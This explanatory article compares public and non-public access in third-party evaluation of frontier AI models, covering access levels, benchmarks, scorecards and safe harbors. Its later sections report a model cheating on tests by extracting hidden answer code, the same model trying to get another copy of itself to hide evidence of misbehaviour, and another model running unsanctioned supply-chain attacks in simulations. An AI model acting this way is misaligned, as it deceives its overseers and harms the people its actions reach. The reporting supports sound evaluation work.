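# Third-party evaluation of frontier AI models: public information compared with non-public access

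## What separates public information from non-public access?

Third-party evaluation of AI is the assessment of an AI model, or of the company that develops it, by someone outside that company. Evaluators include university researchers, non-profit organizations, specialist firms, government institutes and businesses choosing a model to buy. Much of this work concerns frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

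Developers also test their own models and report the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a release. They know their models better than anyone, but they have a commercial interest in the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes outside assessment as a way to build confidence in safety claims and bring in independent methods and expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening Safety with External Testing* adds that outside assessment protects against self-confirmation. Outside evaluators may not have the developer's conflict of interest, but they usually see much less of the model.

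Suppose a university team wants to know how often a newly released model gives wrong advice about drug doses. The team opens an account, pays the listed price and sends a few thousand questions through the model's API, the interface that lets programs send text to the model and receive its replies. The team then scores the answers and publishes a paper. The developer does not need to know about the study, and another team with the same budget can repeat it.

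By contrast, Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, to comment on a pilot report about the risk of sabotage by the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR reviewed the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also describe a METR analysis that drew on the unredacted version of a safety document. Because METR had read the passages withheld from the public, it could say whether the redactions were reasonable, which no number of API queries could have shown.

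### What anyone can get, and what a developer must grant

The university team used public information, meaning whatever any member of the public or ordinary customer can obtain. This includes released products, their APIs, and the weights of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Brundage and colleagues also count system cards, blog posts, interviews, regulatory filings, employees' published research, press coverage and users' public complaints.

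METR had non-public access, which exists only when a developer grants it or a law compels it. A developer might provide versions of a model with few safety measures, the weights of a closed model, or the rules a system uses to route questions to different models. It might also share records, such as logs of deployed systems, accounts of how much computing power went into each training run, board minutes, approval emails and escalation threads. Brundage and colleagues also include interviews with executives and with the employees who run particular processes, attendance at meetings, and even casual conversation with staff.

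Access is non-public if an evaluator needs the developer's permission, regardless of how sensitive the material is or how much skill it takes to use. The same item can therefore go from non-public to public. For example, testing a model the day before its release requires non-public access, but running the same test the day after release does not. A few systems never become public because their developers use them only inside the company.

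### Four kinds of access

Besides permission, access differs in how far into the system an evaluator can see, which Brundage and colleagues divide into four kinds.

Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a system and analyze its outputs. The university team had this and nothing more.

Gray-box access adds a partial view of the system's operation. It might include the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, which developers often hide or summarize. It might also include sampling probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by computing a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one. A black-box tester sees only the token drawn. Access to the probabilities matters most for rare behavior. If a model gives a particular dangerous reply with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least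 once in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a reply that comes up once in 10,000 tries, a tester has less than a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 tries and needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can calculate *p* directly by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's successive tokens.

White-box access gives an evaluator the model's weights, architecture and full activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes an input. The evaluator can then look for internal signs of a behavior that never appears in the output.

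Outside-the-box access covers the training data, source code, logs, internal documents and organizational records that surround the model. Brundage and colleagues also include access to a "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further on data the evaluator chooses.

The first three kinds are cumulative, so white-box access includes gray-box and black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, since a reviewer can read an unredacted risk report without querying the model.

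Other papers define these categories differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access to both the chain of thought and the helpful-only model as black-box, and fine-tuning as gray-box or white-box depending on how much control the evaluator has. An evaluator who reads the chain of thought of a helpful-only model therefore has black-box access under this scheme, but a mixture of gray-box and outside-the-box access under Brundage and colleagues' scheme. Brundage and colleagues are also not quite consistent, since their glossary puts training data under white-box access and their table of access levels puts it outside the box. Readers learn little from the label unless the evaluator also lists what the developer provided.

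### Depth and permission are separate

It is tempting to assume that public means shallow and non-public means deep. Often it does, but all four combinations are possible.

| | Public: no permission needed | Non-public: the developer grants it |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow** | Released API: a university team sends test questions to a model on sale | Early API access: an outside evaluator queries a model before its release |
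| **Deep** | Open-weight model: anyone downloads the weights and studies the activations | Internals of a closed model: the developer lets an outsider examine activations or weights |

Special access usually means early API access, which lets evaluators query a model before the public can, though sometimes only briefly. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

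Researchers who study open-weight models can trace activations, alter the weights and retrain the model without asking anyone for permission. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have proved most useful on these models for uncovering harmful behavior and detecting deliberate underperformance. As of January 2026, they had found no case of outside evaluators piloting white-box access to closed models. At that point, a graduate student with enough hardware could examine a downloaded model more deeply than a government institute could examine a leading closed model.

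Some products on general sale offer a level of access between shallow and deep. Charnock and colleagues mention that customers could fine-tune GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and they class fine-tuning on one's own data as gray-box access. So a paying customer sometimes has a tool that an invited evaluator with only basic pre-release API access lacks.

A company can release a model's weights and still keep other information about the model private. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss, it showed outside reviewers earlier drafts of its risk assessments, including work on fine-tuning the model to increase dangerous capabilities. The reviewers needed OpenAI's permission to see these drafts, which were not about to become public even though the model was. Brundage and colleagues leave open-weight models largely out of their proposals because they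 consider the access problems and safeguards different for these models.

### Borderline cases

A study that uses free API credits from a developer still rests on public information, because research credits change only the price of the queries. This would no longer be true if the credits also gave the researcher access to an unreleased model. Conditions on publication would compromise the researcher's independence without providing any additional access.

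Developers sometimes offer systems with fewer guardrails to vetted customers, such as security firms. This access is non-public, even if several hundred firms share it, because an ordinary buyer cannot get it. It is about as close to public access as non-public access comes, though, since every member can use the same application form and terms, whereas a review like METR's requires an individual agreement. If a developer admits everyone who meets posted criteria, the program seems to differ little from an ordinary sale.

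A raised rate limit, which lets an evaluator send more queries per minute, is technically a privilege, but each query reveals no more than a customer's would. Some tests work only if the evaluator has no privileges. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment would undermine a test of whether a company's monitoring catches abuse spread over several accounts. The researcher needs ordinary accounts for that test, and may also need a safe harbor, which is a promise that the company will not ban or sue people who break its terms in good-faith research. The study still counts as public because a safe harbor discloses nothing.

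The experts who grade developers' safety practices for the AI Safety Index may have informal knowledge about the companies that the public does not. Brundage and colleagues distinguish this from structured, explicit use of non-public information. The distinction seems right because nobody can check what a grader happened to have heard, and no developer agreed to provide it.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

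Evaluators need information and time as well as access to the model. A week with the weights and no documentation may be less useful than a month with an API and a full account of the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three levels of access that grade model access, information and time together. The levels are their interpretation of "appropriate" access, which the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have but does not specify. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

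Safety classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | Queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, a switch for the classifiers | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, token probabilities, classifier responses | Adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning toward a custom objective, direct access to classifiers |
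| **Training data** | Topics included and excluded, areas covered by safety training | As AL1 | Detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the developer curated them |
| **Deployment** | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions | Adds tool configurations and run-time settings | Adds the design of the scaffolding |
| **Developer's own tests** | Assertions about the results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
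| **Safeguards** | List of safeguards, design and performance of the filters | As AL1 | Adds filter thresholds, safety datasets, rules for employee access |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Standard in the EU code** | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The scale's lowest level, AL1, already gives evaluators much more than the public has. Charnock and colleagues summarize it as black-box access with minimal information, but it includes helpful-only versions of the model and the ability to turn the classifiers on or off. The university team in the opening example could buy neither. Public testers fall under a separate heading, "no external access before deployment". The Sonnet 4.5 evaluators had less than a week, which was too short to meet even AL1. Charnock and colleagues believe developers could provide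 AL2 today.

One kind of access can only partly make up for a lack of another. Token probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs, which partly offsets a short testing window. Extra documents do little for an evaluator who has no time to read them. Charnock and colleagues doubt that full knowledge of the training data would let a black-box tester find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior), whereas white-box methods have a much better chance.

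The definitions of these levels have already begun to change. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopted the levels for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, with Google's support. Their AL1 gives the evaluator outputs and basic documentation, with no mention of helpful-only versions or chain of thought, and their AL3 includes the weights and training data outright. They decline to define "sufficient access" and note that the term has no agreed meaning. The access levels also differ from Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies.

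### Producing facts and judging them

Evaluators also differ in what they do with their access. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of the research organization Redwood Research separates fact generation from evidence analysis. Fact generation means learning something new about a model or a developer, typically by running a test. Evidence analysis means judging what the available facts, whoever produced them, imply about risk.

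Either activity can use public or private material. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation generated facts by evaluating models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights. Specialists whom a company hires to break into its own network also generate facts, but they need the company's consent. For analysis, SaferAI uses what developers have published to rate how they manage risk, while METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report relied on material that Anthropic did not release.

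Shlegeris separately tracks whether a published conclusion relies on company facts that the reader cannot see. This depends on both the access the developer granted and what the evaluator publishes. He classes the dangerous-capability tests of METR and the UK AISI as relying on no withheld company facts, although both evaluators have tested models before release. Both withhold some material, but it is their own.

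He doubts that one organization should do both jobs. He thinks outsiders will need to produce only a small share of the facts that bear on risk, with the company reporting the rest, so whoever judges the overall picture will be several steps removed from any particular test and will need different skills. He faults *Frontier AI Auditing* for combining them. The two jobs sometimes overlap in practice (he lists METR's own Frontier Risk Report as both), but the distinction affects any argument about growth, because tests on an unreleased model require working interfaces and computing power, while a review of internal documents requires people whom the company trusts to read them.

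### The claim about scale

In an appendix on the current scope of evaluation, Brundage and colleagues set aside work done without non-public information, such as academic research and customers' testing of products. They call such evaluations important and "inherently easier to scale than evaluations that involve non-public information", but do not explain why there.

The claim that non-public access is inherently difficult to scale seems plausible, since the university team needed an account while METR needed Anthropic's agreement. But "inherently" implies that the difficulty would remain even after developers had standardized their contracts, built secure interfaces and found more evaluators they trusted. If those measures would remove it, the difficulty comes from the field being young and not from non-public access itself. "Scale" could also refer to the number of evaluators, the number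 of models and companies they cover, or how often they can repeat the work as a model changes, and an arrangement might do well on one of these and badly on another. One practical test would be whether a developer could extend an arrangement for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access to some of its internal systems, to more evaluators and more models without negotiating again each time. If it could, "inherently" would look too strong.

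## How do researchers and customers evaluate a model using only public information?

Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. These assessments include academic studies of released models, customers' tests of models on their own work, tests of downloaded weights, and scorecards of what developers have published. They differ widely, but none requires an AI developer's agreement.

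### Academic research on released models

An academic evaluation often begins with a claim that somebody wants to check. By mid-2026, forecasters and AI companies were suggesting that AI agents, models that use tools and work through long tasks on their own, would soon do AI research. Most existing tests gave an agent a number to improve, such as the speed of a training run, and used a program to score the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents handle research without a preset target of this kind.

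Kirgis and colleagues needed research questions that were open, hard and absent from the model's training data. They got them from two groups of researchers who had each submitted a paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made it public. One paper was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was about an alarm that warns users when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the new data differ from the old. The agent received each question without any hint of the answer, and members of the two groups graded its work as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

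The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's API, at the extra-high reasoning setting because the maximum setting often timed out in trials. Each agent ran in OpenClaw, scaffolding that works with several developers' models, and had $3,000 of API credit, six days, rented processors and access to the open web. The choice of scaffolding can determine the result. In an early pilot, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could not use OpenClaw effectively, so a low score there would have been poor evidence of its research ability.

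The agents did all the engineering without help, reviewing the literature, repairing failing machines and running hundreds of experiments, but the papers they wrote were bad. On a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave the personality paper a 2 and the tabular paper a 1. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, and both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the tabular task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffolding and saw similar failures.

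Publication lets other people check the work. The team released the graders' reviews, the agents' code and the run logs. It withheld the logs and agent-written paper for one research question that was still unpublished. Before sharing any results, the team had asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better, and nine of eleven wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in loops of errors. Recording predictions in advance makes it harder to claim afterwards that a result was obvious.

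The study is strong evidence that these particular papers were poor, but much weaker evidence about what agents can do in general. It rests on five runs, two of them pilots, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this.

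Public access also limited the team's choice of model. Anthropic had deliberately restricted what its stronger model, Fable 5, could do in AI research, and the team could not get a version without that restriction. They also could not check OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks. They could give Sol a similar task, but OpenAI's system card does not mention the original one.

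### Testing by customers

Customers usually have the narrower question of whether a product helps with their own work. Published averages are a poor guide to this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which AI tools sped up isolated coding tasks by 21% to 56%, and a field study in which experienced open-source developers became 19% slower.

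Before buying, a firm can collect past tasks with known correct outcomes, run each candidate product on them, and have its staff grade the results without knowing which product produced them. Governments can do the same. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has agreed to support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a federal AI program run by the General Services Administration. But these trials are usually short, so they can miss effects that take months to appear.

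He and colleagues followed one firm for more than two years. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, which he defined as merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it is merged. The company gave the researchers its private code history and its usage logs for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Although the data were private to the company, the study counts as public evaluation here because it needed no special access from the makers of the AI tools.

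Comparing people who used AI with people who did not would have been misleading, since the early adopters were already far more productive. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer with the same developer at an earlier date. Their preferred model has roughly this form:

log(*y*ᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β₁ · Adoptedᵢₜ + β₂ · log(1 + Useᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + εᵢₜ

*y*ᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer *i* opened in month *t*. The term αᵢ accounts for permanent differences between developers, and δₜ accounts for anything that affected all of them in a given month, such as a holiday or the order to double output. Adopted equals 1 in months when the developer used AI, and Use is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the previous month. The term εᵢₜ is random variation. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a coefficient of 0.11 means multiplying output by *e*^0.11, an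 increase of about 12%.

That 12% was the immediate gain when a developer started using AI. At April 2026 usage levels, the model's estimate of the total gain is 46%. Pull requests per active developer per month had more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3, but that increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. Two other methods, which compare developers using AI only with those who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. It seems fairly likely that AI use increased output, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

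The company's records also showed that the extra speed had created more work for reviewers, with the number of pull requests per reviewer doubling. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although reversals would not reveal code that is merely hard to maintain. A benchmark that scores finished code could not have detected any of these changes.

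However, the study provides little evidence about any particular model. Three major models came out during the period, and the logs do not record which one a developer was using. A fake release date that He and colleagues inserted in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases. They also regard the company as an unusually favorable site because it put no limit on AI use. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the company is anonymous and its code is private.

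### Testing an open-weight model

An evaluator who downloads a model can run it on rented or owned hardware, where nobody else can alter it. CAISI (2026) did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This check matters because a badly configured model can seem weaker than it is, and without the check a developer could dismiss a poor result as the evaluator's mistake.

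CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to the list before seeing results. Two had non-public questions. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test of whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The other was a restricted set from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

| Benchmark | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
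| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning) | Restricted | 46% | 63% | 79% |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with ability θᵢ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

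*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI found the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converted ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, V4 should therefore succeed about a quarter of the time.

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 roughly level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. One possible reason is that V4 trails Opus 4.6 by only one and five points on the public questions in the table, but by sixteen and seventeen on the private ones. Public test questions might have leaked into V4's training data, or the private tests might demand skills that V4 lacks. CAISI's results do not show which. Leakage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because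 V4 also trailed on a cybersecurity benchmark that CAISI built from a university's existing challenges.

Evaluators can also look for behavior that developers have little reason to publicize. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese open-weight model, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of it.

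The published results for both models come from their answers to test questions. Evaluators could have used the weights to study the models' internals, but they didn't need to do so to rank the models. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests that use public questions, but nobody outside CAISI can repeat PortBench until CAISI releases it. Releasing it would risk its questions ending up in future training data.

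### Scorecards of published policies

Evaluators can also grade the developer itself. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies on how responsibly they develop and release their systems. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, chose 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators range from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers, and a few are scores on public safety benchmarks.

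The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from system cards, research papers, policies, testimony and the press. They also sent each company a 35-question survey and published the answers. Experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall grade. Anthropic received the highest, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

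Public documents are weak evidence of what a company does. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It left out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it, although theft of the weights would defeat many other safeguards.

A grader must also decide how to score a company that reveals nothing. Buck Shlegeris describes a choice between giving it a bad score and making a best guess. Suppose a typical company would earn 6 out of 10 for security, and two companies that deserve a 3 and an 8 disclose nothing. A grader who guesses gives both a 6, so the weaker company gains three points and has no reason to disclose. A grader who gives both a 0 creates a reason to disclose, but until they do, the stronger company's published score is eight points too low.

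Such errors can make a scorecard less credible to people who know the facts. AI Lab Watch, a website that graded AI companies, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the site less credible or usable.

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to put reputational pressure on companies, which is a reason to penalize silence. One of its indicators is whether a company answered the survey. The five companies that answered took the top five places, and xAI, which stopped answering this year, fell from fourth to seventh. Not answering may have lowered the grades, or companies with little to report may have chosen not to answer. Since the experts chose their own weights, a reader cannot tell how much of an F reflects known bad practice and how much reflects missing evidence. An insurer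 trying to price a risk would need the two reported separately.

### Which topics public evaluators cover

Outsiders choose their own subjects, so nobody ensures that they cover everything. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published when releasing models with 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. It scores how thoroughly each one evaluates seven topics, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation detailed enough to understand and put in context).

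Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, while developers' release reports averaged 0.77. Part of the gap probably comes from how Reuel and colleagues selected the documents. They searched for third-party papers on these topics and kept only the peer-reviewed ones, but they counted developers' reports whether or not they discussed the topics. The pattern across topics is more informative. Outsiders did thorough work on bias, on hateful or otherwise sensitive content, and on models that perform worse for some groups of people, all of which a researcher can study by sending prompts and reading replies.

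Outsiders did almost no evaluation of the working conditions of the people who label training data and moderate content, and they cannot find out what those workers earn by prompting a model. Environmental impact and financial costs are also hard to evaluate, because an outsider needs to know how much computing a developer used and where. One developer told the researchers that some computing providers will not disclose even a data center's zip code, which makes it hard to estimate the emissions from its electricity. Developers' own reporting on environmental impact also fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

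Third-party evaluators also focus more on popular models. American models received the most evaluations, followed by Chinese models, and Reuel and colleagues conclude that less prominent models get little scrutiny of their social effects. The researchers searched mainly for well-known models, which may exaggerate the pattern. Their seven topics exclude dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, so the study does not measure how well public evaluators cover those.

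### Working through a public API

Testing a closed model through its API brings some practical problems that a downloaded model does not.

Rate limits slow the search for rare behavior. A tester needs about 30,000 tries to be fairly sure of catching a reply that appears once in 10,000 tries. At 50 requests a minute, that takes ten hours for one prompt. Testing 100 prompts would take about six weeks of continuous running, and the model might change during that time.

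Models change, and so does the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Researchers can ask for a dated version of a model if the developer offers one, and they can record the date and settings of every run. They can also ask the model the same control questions at the start and end of a study, but they need enough questions to detect a change. If a model answers 80% of them correctly, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs of *n* questions is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / *n*). That is 5.7 percentage points for 100 questions, so a real drop of five points would look like chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, and the same drop would be distinguishable from chance.

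Researchers also depend on software that neither they nor the developer fully controls. In the Kirgis study, OpenClaw mishandled the cryptographic signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning, which caused sessions to crash. The team had to restart the agent 14 times in one run and five in the other, and each restart erased some of the information it was tracking. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, since the two papers had similar faults.

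Leaked questions are harder to deal with, because once a benchmark is on the web, a model may have trained on the answers, and a high score may reflect memorization. Private questions avoid this, but testing a closed model means sending them to the developer's servers and trusting the developer not to train on them. Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own hardware don't face that risk. The unpublished papers that Kirgis and colleagues used solve the problem only until they are published. The personality paper has since come out, so later models may have trained on it, and the next test will need a new paper whose authors agree to its use.

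### Terms of use and safe harbors

Developers' terms forbid some of the most useful tests. To test a model's safeguards, a researcher has to try to defeat them, often by jailbreaking, or writing prompts that get the model to ignore its restrictions. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that companies' policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to national security. Companies had also suspended researchers who reported flaws. A team can therefore start an evaluation without a developer's permission but lose its account before finishing.

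Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. The threat can distort research even if no company carries it out. A graduate student whose thesis depends on API access has good reason to choose a question less likely to lead to a ban.

The proposed remedy is a safe harbor like those in computer security, where many companies and the US Department of Justice already protect good-faith research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one. Stanford HAI expects safe harbors to increase the number, diversity and independence of evaluations.

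Someone who wants help with a cyberattack could claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbors that protect auditors only if they follow established best practices, and they want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. Conditions like these make abuse harder, but they also favor established organizations over a student working alone, who may need protection most.

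Developers have been slow to adopt safe harbors for outside research. In February 2025, Stanford HAI reported that none of the seven companies it had reviewed offered comprehensive protection for such research. Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbors in January 2026, and it is unclear whether any major developer has introduced a comprehensive one since. More companies offer bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with bounties that cover factors in catastrophic risk. But a bounty pays only for the kinds of flaw the company asks about, and a researcher who finds another kind may still be breaking the terms of use.

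## What does an evaluator with non-public access examine?

With a developer's permission, an evaluator can try to defeat a model's safeguards without losing its account. The evaluator may also get versions of the model that are not publicly available and documents that few outsiders have read. In exchange, the developer usually has some control over what the evaluator publishes.

### From agreement to publication

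METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the steps of one such engagement. Anthropic's Risk Reports present its case about how dangerous its models are. In the February 2026 edition, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, like its weaker models, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

METR reviewed the section that made this argument but not two sections on chemical and biological weapons, a field in which it says it lacks expertise. A nondisclosure agreement bound both organizations.

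Work began on March 6, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR a confidential supplement to the report. The team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic an itemized list of disagreements on March 25, a draft review on April 14 and the finished text on April 27. The list let Anthropic correct misreadings and supply missing evidence before METR settled its conclusions, and plan changes to its own report before any criticism appeared.

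Anthropic then checked the text, mainly for confidential information. It could redact passages and, because the process was still a pilot, veto publication. It did neither, and METR published the review on May 8.

### Testing a model before release: GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator whose job is to test a model replaces most of this reading with experiments. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had provided before release. Through an API, METR could use the final version, a version that showed its raw chain of thought, and a "railfree" version, evidently one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its Codex scaffolding and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report.

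METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of roughly this form to the results of many software tasks:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−β(log *h* − log *t*))

*P* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply *P* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is 50%. A strong model completes nearly all the short tasks, so the estimate of *h* depends heavily on a few long ones.

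Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70% if the evaluator counts it as success, and 40% if the evaluator excludes the five attempts where the model cheated. The choice of how to count cheating changed Sol's estimated time horizon by a factor of more than twenty.

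| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The standard method may give too low a figure, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives a result far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The prompts and the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. In July 2026, AISI also reported finding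 cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment about risk on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was less independent than the testing because part of the evidence came from OpenAI.

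OpenAI also told METR about incidents its monitoring had caught while staff were using the model internally. In some, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected these incidents, because a company able to do so would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought. A model penalized for what it writes there could learn to hide its intentions.

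This inference holds only if the worse tendencies would be about as visible as the ones OpenAI caught. A model that was good at concealment would produce few observed incidents, as would a well-behaved one. METR raises this problem for future models and thinks traditional pre-release testing cannot solve it because solving it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Government testing: GPT-6 Astra

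AISI is part of the UK government, but it describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary collaboration. It got access to GPT-6 Astra before the public did. OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its critical threshold for cybersecurity, partly because the model had built a chain of exploits that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI wanted safeguards against criminals using the model and against the model taking unauthorized actions on its own.

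AISI examined the second danger in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In several earlier incidents, AI agents told only to complete a cybersecurity test had attacked real organizations. AISI gave Astra similar assignments inside a simulation, so nothing the model did could reach a live system. The simulation was run by Petri, a tool in which language models imitate the systems that the tested model interacts with. AISI also ran the tests with the model's cyber classifiers switched off to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

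According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

A customer cannot run this test. The released version has safeguards that OpenAI designed to refuse or block advanced cyber activity, so a customer sees the combined effect of the model and its safeguards. If a model without safeguards would complete an attack in a share *a* of runs, and safeguards stop a share *s* of those attacks, the customer observes a rate of *a*(1 − *s*). If safeguards stopped 95% of Astra's attacks, the observed rate would be about 1.5%. A much safer model that completed attacks in 3% of runs without safeguards would produce the same rate if its safeguards stopped only half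 of them. AISI could tell these cases apart because it could measure *a* directly.

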